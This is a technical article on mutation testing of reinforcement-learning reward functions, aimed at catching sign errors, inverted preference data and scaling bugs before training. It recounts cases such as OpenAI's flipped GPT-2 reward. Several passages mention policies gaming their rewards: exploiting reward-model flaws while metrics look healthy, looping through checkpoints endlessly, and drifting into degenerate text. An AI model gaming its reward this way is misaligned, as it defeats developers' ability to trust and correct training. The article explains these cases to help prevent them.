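# Catching Sign Errors and Inverted Rewards Before Training with Mutation Testing

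## How rewards steer training, and how planted faults test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests catch faults. An engineer makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each and runs the tests on every copy. If a faulty copy passes all the tests, the tests would also miss that fault if a programmer introduced it by accident. The technique dates from the 1970s, and engineers have used it mostly on ordinary software.

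A reward function is code that gives a number to a behaviour or an answer, and training a machine learning system tries to raise that number. This code is often only a few lines long, but one wrong minus sign can train the system towards the opposite of what its designers want. Finding the mistake late can waste a lot of computing time. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a single experimental run in research on scaling up reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor). The reinforcement learning stage of one open language model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, used 200 GPUs for four weeks. Planting faults in the reward function could show, before such a run starts, whether its tests would miss an inverted sign.

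### Policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

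return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the policy and its environment.

Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random. Over many episodes, the actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the policy learns to heat the room when it is cold.

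In this set-up, the target of 70 degrees appears only in the reward. If a programmer reverses the comparison, the reward will be 1 whenever the room is more than two degrees off target. The same algorithm, working just as well, will then learn to do something like leave the heater off permanently.

### Learning the reward from human preferences

For a language model, the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the reward is usually one number per response with no discounting. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, that program (called a grader or verifier) returns the reward. Nobody can write a short program that checks whether an answer is helpful or a summary is good, so developers learn the reward from people instead, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

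The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt with a response and outputs a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second at σ(r₁ − r₂). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

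loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen response scores two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points below, the loss is about 2.13. Lowering the loss therefore pushes chosen responses up and rejected ones down. In code this takes one line:

```
loss = -logsigmoid(rewards_chosen - rewards_rejected).mean()
```

Either of two mistakes in that line inverts the reward model. Dropping the leading minus sign makes the loss negative, which the correct loss never is, so an attentive engineer could spot the mistake in the log. If the two names are swapped, though, the loss stays positive and looks normal.

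Experts can also overlook the first slip, at least in print. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, had people pick the best of four texts and gives the loss for learning from these choices without its minus sign. Anyone who minimised the formula as printed would train a reward model to give the preferred text the lowest score. The researchers' code presumably had the sign right, since people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

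With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to raise its score, but they add a brake. A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that strays too far can find high scores for nonsense. When Ziegler and colleagues trained for positive sentiment without a brake, they got strings of words such as "easily easily easily". The brake is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The full objective is to maximise

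E[r] − β·KL(policy ‖ reference)

where E[r] is the average reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the code subtracts β·log(π/π_ref), with π the probability the policy gives to that response and π_ref the probability under the reference model. If the policy has doubled the probability and β is 0.1, the response loses about 0.07 points. Writing plus for minus, or turning the ratio upside down, converts this penalty into a bonus for drifting. A scaling error keeps the sign and gets the size wrong: Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and a typed 0.003 would have left the brake nearly off.

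*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method of that name, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with β·log(π/π_ref) in place of each score, so swapping chosen and rejected inverts it in the same way.

### Why an inverted reward raises no error

A sign error in the reward doesn't stop the program with an error message, as a missing file or mismatched array shapes would, because −3 is a valid number even where +3 was correct. The optimiser computes gradients from the wrong reward and changes the weights to raise it, so the average reward climbs as it would in a correct run.

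Training a reward model on swapped preference pairs looks exactly like training it on correctly ordered ones. A model that outputs r on correctly ordered pairs has the same loss as one that outputs −r on swapped pairs. The last layer is normally linear, so the network can produce −r as easily as r by negating that layer's weights. The loss should therefore fall in the same way, and accuracy on held-out pairs should be just as high if those pairs went through the same faulty pipeline.

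The logged reward rises only if the log records the number that the optimiser receives. Most libraries minimise, so training code passes them the negative of the objective, and a programmer can omit the minus sign or apply it twice there too. If that happens after the reward is logged, the logged reward falls, which someone watching the chart may notice, but a mistake inside the reward function causes no such fall. Ziegler and colleagues discovered one flipped reward only after the run had finished.

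Training metrics can look normal under other silent faults too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a policy that learns to exploit flaws in its reward model. The loss decreases and the reward curves look healthy, but the human evaluation that would reveal the decline does not run alongside training. The same paper reports wrong gradients in TRL, an open training library from the company Hugging Face. They persisted through whole runs while the loss fell, until a contributor compared the code with the published specification.

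Some silent faults are easy to expose. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a bug in the mask that selects which pieces of text count towards the loss. If the mask is all zeros, the model learns nothing, but the run continues. Adding one line that stops the program when the mask is empty makes the failure visible. Sign errors have no equally general check, because both signs are valid values. To catch a sign error, a test needs a case where somebody knows which behaviour should score higher, and engineers need a way to tell whether their tests contain enough such cases.

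### Mutation testing on a three-line function

Take a reward that pays for quality and charges a tenth of a point for each word, so that long-winded answers lose:

```
def reward(quality, length):
    penalty = 0.1 * length
    return quality - penalty
```

Suppose the engineers have written one test, requiring an answer of quality 5 and length 0 to score 5. They first run it on the original function, and it passes. If it had failed, they could not use it to learn anything about a planted fault.

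Next they make one change to the function and leave the test alone. The changed copy is called a mutant, and the rule for making the change, such as "replace a minus with a plus", is called a mutation operator. They rerun the test on the mutant and record it as killed if at least one test fails, or as survived if every test passes. Then they restore the original and make the next change. The table gives the results for five mutants. Its last column is for a second test that the engineers haven't written yet.

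| Change to the function | First test: `reward(5, 0)` should be 5 | Second test: `reward(5, 10)` should be 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 5, passes | 4, passes |
| `quality - penalty` to `quality + penalty` | 5, passes | 6, fails |
| `0.1` to `1.0` | 5, passes | −5, fails |
| `0.1 * length` to `0.1 + length` | 4.9, fails | −5.1, fails |
| `quality - penalty` to `-quality - penalty` | −5, fails | −6, fails |
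| `0.1 * length` to `length * 0.1` | 5, passes | 4, passes |

The change in the bottom row does not affect any result, so it is an equivalent mutant and no test should fail on it. The mutation score excludes equivalent mutants. It is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of remaining mutants. With the first test alone, the score is two out of four, or 50%.

That single test runs every line of the function, so a line-coverage report would show full coverage. But the test passes whether the function applies a length penalty or a length bonus, because the two are the same at length zero. The surviving mutant reveals this gap. Once the engineers add a case with a length of ten words, the tests kill all four mutants and the score is 100%.

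Somebody worked out the figures 5 and 4 in the column headings from the reward's purpose, not from the function. The source of a test's correct result is called the test oracle. *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (Cummings, 2019) summarises a 1979 report by the technique's founders as saying that a program P is correct if P(x) = f(x) for every input x, where f is the oracle. Nobody can try every input, so engineers need a smaller set of tests and a reason to trust it.

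### Why small faults might be enough

The case for planting small faults rests on two hypotheses that go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers mostly "create programs that are close to being correct", a phrase from the 1978 paper quoted in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021). If so, small changes to the code imitate real mistakes fairly well. The coupling effect is the observation that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, so engineers need not plant every combination of faults.

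Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, stated the logic more exactly. The tester assumes that either the program P or some program close to it is correct, then looks for test inputs on which P gives the right results and every close rival that behaves differently gives a different result from P at least once. Such inputs rule out those rivals, leaving P as the correct program. Because there are far too many rivals to try, the method tests a small subset, the mutants, and relies on the coupling effect for the rest. Budd and colleagues posed both hypotheses as questions to investigate, and the evidence gathered since is stronger for the coupling effect than for the assumption that P is at least close to a correct program.

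Mutation testing is well suited to a single sign error, because the faulty reward is one character away from the correct one. It is less suited to two sign errors, because they can cancel. If the reward is negated and the optimiser wrongly minimises it, the policy trains in the right direction until someone fixes one of the two errors. A reward that measures the wrong thing altogether, such as the length of a conversation instead of its usefulness, is too different from the correct program for a mutation operator to turn one into the other.

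In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) argue that the hypotheses behind mutation testing transfer badly to trained models. An optimisation procedure produces the weights, so no competent programmer wrote them, and nobody can say how close a network is to "the correct version" of itself. They ask researchers to state which code is under test and which code tests it. Their objection mostly doesn't apply to reward functions, because people write those by hand. Here the code under test is the reward code, and the mutants are altered copies of it, made before any model has trained on it.

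### How a survivor leads to a real bug

A mutation score measures how good the tests are, not whether the original program is correct. Suppose the mistake is already there, and the last line of the function reads `quality + penalty`. The one existing test still passes because it uses a length of zero, which makes the penalty zero, so the sign has no effect. A mutation tool now replaces the plus with a minus. The mutant survives, even though it is correct and the original is faulty. The tool cannot identify the correct version and reports only that the tests do not distinguish the two.

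An engineer has to find the bug in the next step. The surviving mutant prompts the engineer to write a test with a longer answer and work out from the purpose of the reward that `reward(5, 10)` should be 4. The new test exposes the bug by failing on the original code, which returns 6. Developers do seem to respond to surviving mutants in roughly this way. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study of developers at Google, observed that they used mutants as concrete guides for improving both their code and their tests, and did not merely write the smallest test that would kill each one.

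The step fails if the engineer takes the expected value from the program's output. Someone in a hurry might run the faulty function, see 6 and write a test that requires 6. That test passes on the original function and kills the mutant. The mutation score goes up, but the bonus for long answers stays in the code, and the test suite will fail for anyone who corrects the fault.

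## Recorded reward and preference-data bugs

Few people have published accounts of reward bugs, and most of those accounts are a single paragraph or a forum thread. The details still matter, because a planted fault is most useful when it resembles a mistake that programmers make.

### Two flipped signs in a GPT-2 run

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the clearest public case of a flipped reward, the one mentioned earlier. The researchers were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. While refactoring the code (reorganising it without meaning to change what it does), they introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote natural English but was now trained towards negative sentiment. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to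 sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only once training had finished.

OpenAI adds that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, and that the second flip prevented this. The paragraph includes no code, so the following explanation is an interpretation based on the objective r − β·KL that Ziegler and colleagues used. Negating the whole expression gives −r + β·KL, which rewards both badly rated text and moving away from the reference model. The reference model gives gibberish a very low probability, so a policy that writes gibberish gets a very large reward. Flipping the KL term a second time gives −r − β·KL. This still rewards badly rated text, but it penalizes moving away from the reference model, so the policy has to stay close to normal English.

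Suppose the reference model writes pleasant text half the time, nasty text half the time, and gibberish once in a trillion attempts. Pleasant text scores 1, nasty text −1 and gibberish 0, and β is 0.1. A policy that always writes one kind of text has a KL of ln(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of writing that kind. The KL is 0.69 for pleasant or nasty text and 27.6 for gibberish.

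| Objective | Always pleasant | Always nasty | Always gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − β·KL (correct) | **0.93** | −1.07 | −2.76 |
| −r + β·KL (whole reward negated) | −0.93 | 1.07 | **2.76** |
| −r − β·KL (KL term flipped again) | −1.07 | **0.93** | −2.76 |

The same holds beyond the toy example. The policy that maximises −r − β·KL gives each text a probability proportional to π_ref·e^(−r/β), where π_ref is its probability under the reference model. So text that people disliked becomes more likely, but text that the reference model would almost never write stays rare. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

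"Flipping the reward" must mean negating the whole expression, with the KL term changing sign again somewhere else. If the bug had simply negated r once and the KL term once, the result would have been −r + β·KL, which would produce gibberish and contradict the account. The formula was instead −r − β·KL, so a single minus sign in front of the reward model's score would have done the same damage.

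OpenAI suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a training run, just as any Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord. This implies that labellers were reading the explicit text while the people who could have stopped the run slept. The labellers' low ratings could not correct the model either, because better ratings would only have made the reward model more accurate about what people disliked, and the policy was being trained to produce text they disliked.

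### Preference data that put bad answers first

A reward model can learn from its data to score worse answers higher, even when the training code is correct. UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which a language model writes a critique of each answer and gives it an overall score. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the dataset's chosen responses by score and read those at the top. Many were poor and had harsh critiques, yet their overall score was 10, the highest possible.

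dvsrepo (2023), in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, reported that responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones such as 10, 8 or 7.5. Nobody in the discussion identified the faulty line of code. The suggested repair was to divide the affected scores by ten, which would fit a lost decimal point: 1.0 becomes 10 and 0.75 becomes 7.5.

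A second contributor ran a sentiment classifier over the critiques to find the bad records. About 1,800 records, roughly 3% of a dataset of more than 62,000, combined a score of 10 with a negative critique. Among records that scored at least 5, higher scores tended to go with more positive critiques, with a correlation of 0.35. Among the nearly 10,000 that scored at least 9, higher scores tended to go with more negative critiques, with a correlation of −0.60. A check on the whole dataset would have looked healthy despite this inversion among the top scores, where a pipeline picks its chosen responses. These figures are rough because the classifier also made mistakes, such as labeling a critique of an empty answer positive with 99% confidence.

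The faulty scores were already in the preference data for Zephyr, an open chat model from Hugging Face, when Argilla noticed them. Nobody involved reported how much the scores harmed Zephyr. Argilla instead trained its own model, Notus, on UltraFeedback's other ratings, and dvsrepo wrote that avoiding the overall score gave a better model.

In another dataset, the wrong order came from assuming that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 give the best answers. Each of the 12,859 Orca preference pairs marks the answer from one of these models as chosen. Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* describes how the company shuffled each pair, so that position would not reveal which response was marked as chosen, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate both. GPT-4 Turbo rated the rejected response higher in about 2,000 pairs, or 16%, and rated about 4,000 pairs as ties.

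The 2,000 pairs are disagreements with another language model, which can also be wrong, so some of the original labels may be correct. Argilla did get a better model after swapping those pairs, but it had also removed ties, pairs with low scores and some questions that appear in a common maths dataset, leaving only 5,922 pairs. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

Suspicious pairs also appear in a later dataset built on UltraFeedback. *RE-PO* (2025) introduces a training method that estimates how likely each preference label is to be right. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to categorize a text, and both responses correctly answer 13. The rejected response adds a short explanation, while the chosen one continues with a long series of unrelated problems, some with wrong answers. The method estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was right. Nobody has traced the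 cause, which could be a bug or a bad judgement.

### Rewards with the wrong sign only some of the time

A DeepLearning.AI course exercise trains a model to write less toxic summaries. A classifier gives each summary a "nothate" score and a "hate" score, and the code uses the first score in the list as the reward. Students pointed out in *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop*, a thread on the course forum, that the classifier lists the higher-scoring class first. For a clean text in the thread, the first score is 3.1 for "nothate", as intended. For a toxic text, it is 2.8 for "hate", when the reward should have been −3.2. Toxic text therefore receives nearly as much reward as clean text, and its reward rises with the classifier's confidence that it is hateful.

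The bug did little harm in the exercise, because almost all the summaries were clean and the first score was nearly always the right one. A student found it by comparing the classifier's output for the two kinds of text. Looking up the score by its label fixes the bug in a few lines. Another student later reported that the bug was still there. The course staff replied that they had escalated it some time earlier, then postponed the fix again when they found a second problem: the classifier was also reading the original text the model had to summarise.

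The sign of a term can also change while the program runs, even if every line of code is correct. The *Training FAQ* in Hugging Face's TRL documentation warns that this can happen to the KL penalty. The code estimates the KL from the words that the policy generates, by comparing their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The true KL is never negative, but the estimate can be if the generator does not sample freely from the policy. For example, the generator may block the end-of-text marker until the text reaches a minimum length. The policy can then put most of its probability on the blocked marker, which leaves less for the words that the generator does pick. A word with a probability of 0.2 under the reference model and 0.02 under the policy contributes ln(0.1), or −2.3, to the estimate. The code subtracts β times the estimate, so a negative estimate turns the penalty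 into a bonus.

Hugging Face notes that this bonus may be easier for a model to exploit than the task itself. The FAQ describes a known hazard without dating any particular incident. Checking the formula for a wrong sign would not reveal the fault, which comes from how the generator's settings interact with the formula.

### Errors of size in shared training code

*Evaluation Blindness* describes an error of magnitude in TRL's code for GRPO, a training method that scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. The code should have corrected the KL term using each token's own ratio of policy probability to reference probability (a token is a word or part of a word). When users chose an option that handles whole sequences, the code instead used the response's average ratio for every token.

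If a four-token response has ratios of 0.5, 1, 1 and 3.5, the average is 1.5, so the correction is three times too large for the first token and less than half the right size for the last, though each correction still has the right sign. *Evaluation Blindness* could not establish how many runs the bug had affected and did not measure the damage.

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from two comparable bugs. Both affected supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, so they distorted a loss rather than a reward. One was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, DeepSpeed processes a batch in smaller pieces and adds up their gradients. From September 2024, only the first piece's gradients reached the optimiser if users had moved it from the graphics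 processors to the main processor.

The other bug was in OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. These training frameworks averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages, so a token in a batch of 100 tokens counted ten times as much as a token in a batch of 1,000.

On a 7-billion-parameter maths model, correcting both bugs raised the average benchmark score from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix accounted for most of the gain. Several research groups had published new training methods that seemed to beat the standard one because their comparison models had been trained with faulty code. With both bugs fixed, the standard method outscored every published alternative that Limozin and colleagues evaluated on maths problems. They found the bugs by comparing frameworks, as the loss and gradients in the faulty runs looked wrong only when compared with those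 from a correct run. The DeepSpeed fix, made more than a year after the bug appeared, moved a single function call.

A reward of the wrong size can invert the result even when every sign is right. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) includes a planted example from a grid game with small and large treasures. The researchers cut the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so the agent does better by staying near the small treasures than by travelling to a large one.

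### What a survey of 2,787 posts found

For *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) examined 2,787 posts about reinforcement learning programs to learn which faults are typical. Of these, 1,120 were bug reports, proposed changes and commits (saved code changes) from GitHub, and 1,667 were questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Two of the researchers labelled each post and then settled their disagreements. The team sorted the real faults into 48 types.

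Eight of the types concern the reward function:

- a poorly designed reward, for instance with badly chosen weights
- a reward that arrives too rarely to learn from
- a reward that does not cover everything the agent might do
- a "shaping" bonus, added to make learning smoother, whose underlying value is not zero at the last step, as it should be
- missing scaling or normalisation
- unnecessary normalisation
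- a reward wrapper (code that modifies the reward) applied after the program has normalised the observations
- a badly chosen discount factor

There is no type for a flipped sign. Missing scaling comes closest, since it too leaves a reward multiplied by the wrong number.

The same team turned its fault types into 15 mutation operators and built eight of them. It did not build "Change Reward Scale" because that operator would have needed custom code for every environment. The only reward operator it built changes the discount factor, so an engineer who wants to plant sign errors in a reward function will need other operators.

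A fault list from the neighbouring field of optimisation modelling does include the sign error. *OptArgus* (2026) classifies mistakes that language models make when they write optimisation models, with separate entries for a wrong sign on one term of the objective and for maximising what should be minimised. In its example, a warehouse should minimise the sum of its shipping, storage and shortage costs. If the shortage cost has a minus sign, running out of stock lowers the total, so the plan may include avoidable shortages. Much of the plan can still look sensible because the other two terms and the overall direction are correct.

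### Rare, quickly fixed or left out?

The gap in the survey could mean that flipped rewards are rare, but it could also result from how Thomas and colleagues built their list. They started from an earlier list of faults and left out five of its eleven categories. One reason they gave for leaving out a category was that the fault was "a generic coding error", which also describes a minus typed for a plus. They don't say whether they excluded any sign errors for this reason.

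Their sample also included only problems that somebody noticed and wrote about. They took GitHub bug reports with a label such as "bug" or "error", GitHub commits containing the word "fix", and Stack Exchange questions with an accepted answer. The sample therefore misses errors that programmers correct before committing the code, such as a minus sign that makes a simulated robot walk backwards.

Such quick repairs are probably common, since a complete inversion in a small simulation is hard to miss. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) studied 308 bugs in DeepSpeed and two similar libraries and found that 48% needed only minimal code changes, which is some evidence that training bugs in general are easy to repair. But a bug that is easy to repair can still take a long time to find. Most of the bugs in that study showed up as crashes, wrong results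 or failed builds, which are easier to notice than a flipped reward.

Failed runs also tend to stay private. *What Broke & Why* describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked, and mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that its researchers had often discovered a drop in the quality of their human labels only after training ended.

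This record is not enough to calculate how often these bugs occur. Most plausibly, programmers flip whole rewards fairly often and usually notice within minutes, while partial faults last longer. The toxicity exercise worked on almost all of its inputs, the known error did not affect about 97% of UltraFeedback's scores, and the models trained with faulty loss weights still learned. But these are only a handful of cases, and they include only bugs that somebody eventually caught.

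The table sorts the bugs by the kind of change involved, because an engineer needs to know this to plant a similar fault. Some kinds have no confirmed public case of their own.

| Kind of fault | What changes | What training then favours | Closest recorded case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward negated | r − β·KL becomes −r + β·KL | Drifting from the reference model, which ends in gibberish | None confirmed alone; OpenAI describes the usual result |
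| One term negated | A penalty becomes a bonus, or the reverse | Whatever that term should discourage | Negative KL estimates, a hazard described by Hugging Face |
| Two flips that mask each other | r − β·KL becomes −r − β·KL | Fluent text that people rate lowest | The GPT-2 run of 2019 |
| Wrong scale | The sign is right but the size is wrong | Too much of one thing, and sometimes the wrong behaviour | The TRL, DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF bugs, none of them in the reward function itself |
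| Swapped fields | Chosen and rejected responses change places | The worse response | About 2,000 disputed Orca pairs, from an assumption and not a coding slip |
| Score direction misread | A low score counts as a high one | Answers that the judge rated worst | UltraFeedback, for about 3% of records |
| One slice of the data inverted | The sign is wrong for one class of input | Worse behaviour within that class | The toxicity exercise |

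## Writing tests that know which way the reward should point

A surviving mutant is informative only if some test could have killed it. If a suite checks only that the reward is a number and that the program finishes, every sign error survives and the engineer learns only that the suite is weak. So the tests come first, and their expected results have to come from the purpose of the reward. Different kinds of test catch different faults, and some break more often than others when the reward is changed deliberately.

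Take a reward for answers to programming questions. It pays one point for a correct answer and up to a fifth of a point for tidiness, and it charges a thousandth of a point per word:

```
def reward(correct, tidy, words):
    return 1.0 * correct + 0.2 * tidy - 0.001 * words
```

Here `correct` is 0 or 1, and `tidy` runs from 0 to 1.

### Exact values and orderings

The most direct test compares the output with a value worked out by hand, but it can miss sign errors if the inputs are poorly chosen. A correct answer with a tidiness of 0.5 and 100 words is a poor test case because the sum is 1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 1, and reversing both of the smaller terms gives 1 − 0.1 + 0.1, which is also 1. With 300 words, the sum is 0.8, and every other combination of signs gives a different total. The 300-word test also catches errors of size. If someone types 0.01 for the penalty per word, the result is −1.9.

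Tests that check exact reward values fail whenever someone retunes the weights. An engineer who deliberately raises the tidiness weight to 0.3 has to recalculate the expected value, and may be tempted to paste in whatever the program now returns.

An ordering test needs only two behaviours and agreement about which is better. For example, `reward(1, 0.5, 300)` must exceed `reward(0, 0.5, 300)`. The most useful pairs differ in only one respect, so a single term decides the result. Three such pairs check the signs of all three terms here, and the tests still pass when someone retunes the weights. But they miss scaling errors, because a weight of any size passes if its sign is right.

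When a task has many steps, the test should compare whole episodes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) mentions a racing agent that collects points by looping through checkpoints forever instead of finishing the race. Reaching a checkpoint should score more than missing one, so a step-by-step test passes. The fault shows only when a test compares the return of the endless loop with that of a finished race.

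Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split a set of human preferences into pairs that a hand-written reward ranks as people did and pairs that it does not. They use the split to train a correction to the reward, but an engineer could also treat each pair in the second group as a failed ordering test. Both the preferences and the known-answer pairs used to check preference data must come from outside the pipeline under test.

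### Published driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran ordering tests by hand. They closely studied ten of 19 papers that train driving policies by reinforcement learning. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of two simple trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Presumably everyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

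A reward can score a crash above staying parked even when the collision term has the right sign, if the penalty is too small. Suppose a reward adds one point per kilometre and subtracts three for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip scores 5 − 3 = 2, while a parked car scores 0.

The two reward functions that passed this test did badly on a stricter one. Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

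G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

G is the return of a trip. If the collision charge in the invented example rises to 100 points, a crash scores −95 and a successful trip scores 10, so p is 95/105, or about 0.905. That works out at one crash per 100 km, and any policy that crashes less often than that beats the parked car. Among the published rewards, the most cautious would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where road safety standards don't apply.)

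If the collision penalty is heavy, a policy that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value during training. If the penalty is raised this way, the engineer should run the ordering test on the final value.

They also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that merely tends to accompany good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. An ordering test that requires a higher score for fewer lane changes would confirm that the code does what its programmer intended, but it would also pass when the higher score goes to a car that stays in its lane beside an unpredictable pedestrian. It is safer to compare outcomes, such as arriving, crashing or being late.

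All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, in which they trained a policy, watched it and adjusted the reward. This exposes glaring faults, but checking each adjustment takes another training run. A bad episode from such a run can supply a quick test for later. The engineer edits out the undesirable behaviour, changes as little else as possible, and requires the edited episode to score higher than the original.

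### Trade-offs between terms

Comparing a crash with a parked car tests the relative size of the progress and safety terms as well as their signs. The programming reward needs a similar test, in which a correct but untidy answer must beat a wrong but tidy one. The test is most demanding when the correct answer is as untidy and long-winded as the designers would tolerate. A correct answer with no tidiness and 300 words scores 0.7, while a perfectly tidy wrong answer with almost no words scores 0.2.

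If someone types 2.0 for the tidiness weight, the wrong answer scores 2.0 and the trade-off test fails. It also fails if the penalty per word is ten times too large, since the correct answer then scores −2. Tests of simple orderings would pass in both cases. But the trade-off test would still pass with a tidiness weight of 0.6 or 0.02.

A second trade-off sets a lower limit on the tidiness weight. The designers might decide that tidiness is worth 50 extra words, so a tidy correct answer of 350 words must score higher than an untidy correct one of 300. With the intended weight of 0.2, the tidy answer scores 0.85 and the untidy one 0.7. With a weight of 0.02, the tidy answer scores only 0.67 and the test fails. Together the two tests accept tidiness weights between 0.05 and 0.7, which leaves room for tuning but still catches a misplaced decimal point in either direction.

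These tests matter most when one reward term is much easier to earn than another. *Debugging RL*, a guide from the makers of the PyTorch machine learning library, advises checking whether an agent favours one component of its reward, because that component may be easier to optimise. For example, a language model can probably learn neat formatting sooner than correct programming.

### Properties that must hold for random inputs

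Hand-picked cases cover only the situations that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, the engineer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates random inputs and looks for one that breaks it. A natural rule for rewards is that adding a violation never raises the score. In the programming example:

```
for any correct, tidy, words and extra > 0:
    reward(correct, tidy, words + extra) < reward(correct, tidy, words)
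```

The comparison is a strict "less than" because a reward that ignored length altogether would pass with "less than or equal". Some rewards need the weaker rule, for instance when a penalty stops growing at a fixed limit. In those cases, a separate test should confirm that the penalty is not always zero.

Random inputs are most useful against faults that affect one slice of the data, like the one in the toxicity exercise, where only hateful text got the wrong score. Whether they find the fault depends on how often the generator produces that slice. If the slice makes up 3% of inputs, 100 independent draws miss it about 5% of the time. If it makes up 0.1%, they miss it about 90% of the time, so the engineer should make the generator produce rare but important cases more often.

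In *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (ICFP 2023), Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues applied such tests to reinforcement learning and used mutants to measure how good the tests were. They programmed eight problems, including a car that must brake before an obstacle and a pumping station for drinking water. They wrote six generic tests, meant for any reinforcement learning problem, and others specific to each problem. Three of the tests for the braking car came from bugs in their own first version, where the car's position could become negative and braking could move a stopped car or send a moving one backwards.

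A tool called Stryker then made the mutants. The tests killed at least 90% of them for six of the eight problems, and this share of problems is the 75% in the paper's summary. For the other two, the tests killed 73% of the mutants for the pumping station and 77% for a car climbing a hill. Across all eight, they killed 167 of 194 valid mutants, or 86%. Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, reports that the generic tests alone killed almost half of all the mutants.

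None of those mutants swapped a plus for a minus in a reward function. The researchers used Scala, and Stryker's Scala version changes comparisons, conditions and logical operators but not arithmetic. They wrote a script to swap plus and minus, but used it only on two learning algorithms, where the tests killed all six mutants. Stryker may have changed a comparison inside a reward, such as the one that decides whether the car has hit the obstacle, but the paper does not break its results down by function. The successful generic tests checked how the program simplifies the state and recognises the end of an episode. None of the generic tests compares two rewards, so we can't use the "almost half" figure to estimate how many reward sign errors they would catch.

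Two of the tests for the braking car check the direction of the reward. The car gets −100 if it reaches the obstacle at position 10. Otherwise its reward equals its braking action, from −10 for the hardest braking to −0.001 for the gentlest. One test requires a car further from the obstacle to score at least as much as a nearer one with the same speed and action. The other requires a slower car to score at least as much as a faster one with the same position and action.

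Varshosaz and colleagues did not plant sign errors in this reward, but the formulas show what would happen. If −100 became +100, the first test would fail once it compared a crashed car with one that had stopped short. If the braking term lost its minus sign, the hardest braking would earn 10 points, and both tests would still pass because they only compare cars that brake equally hard. A third test that compares gentle with hard braking from the same state would kill that mutant.

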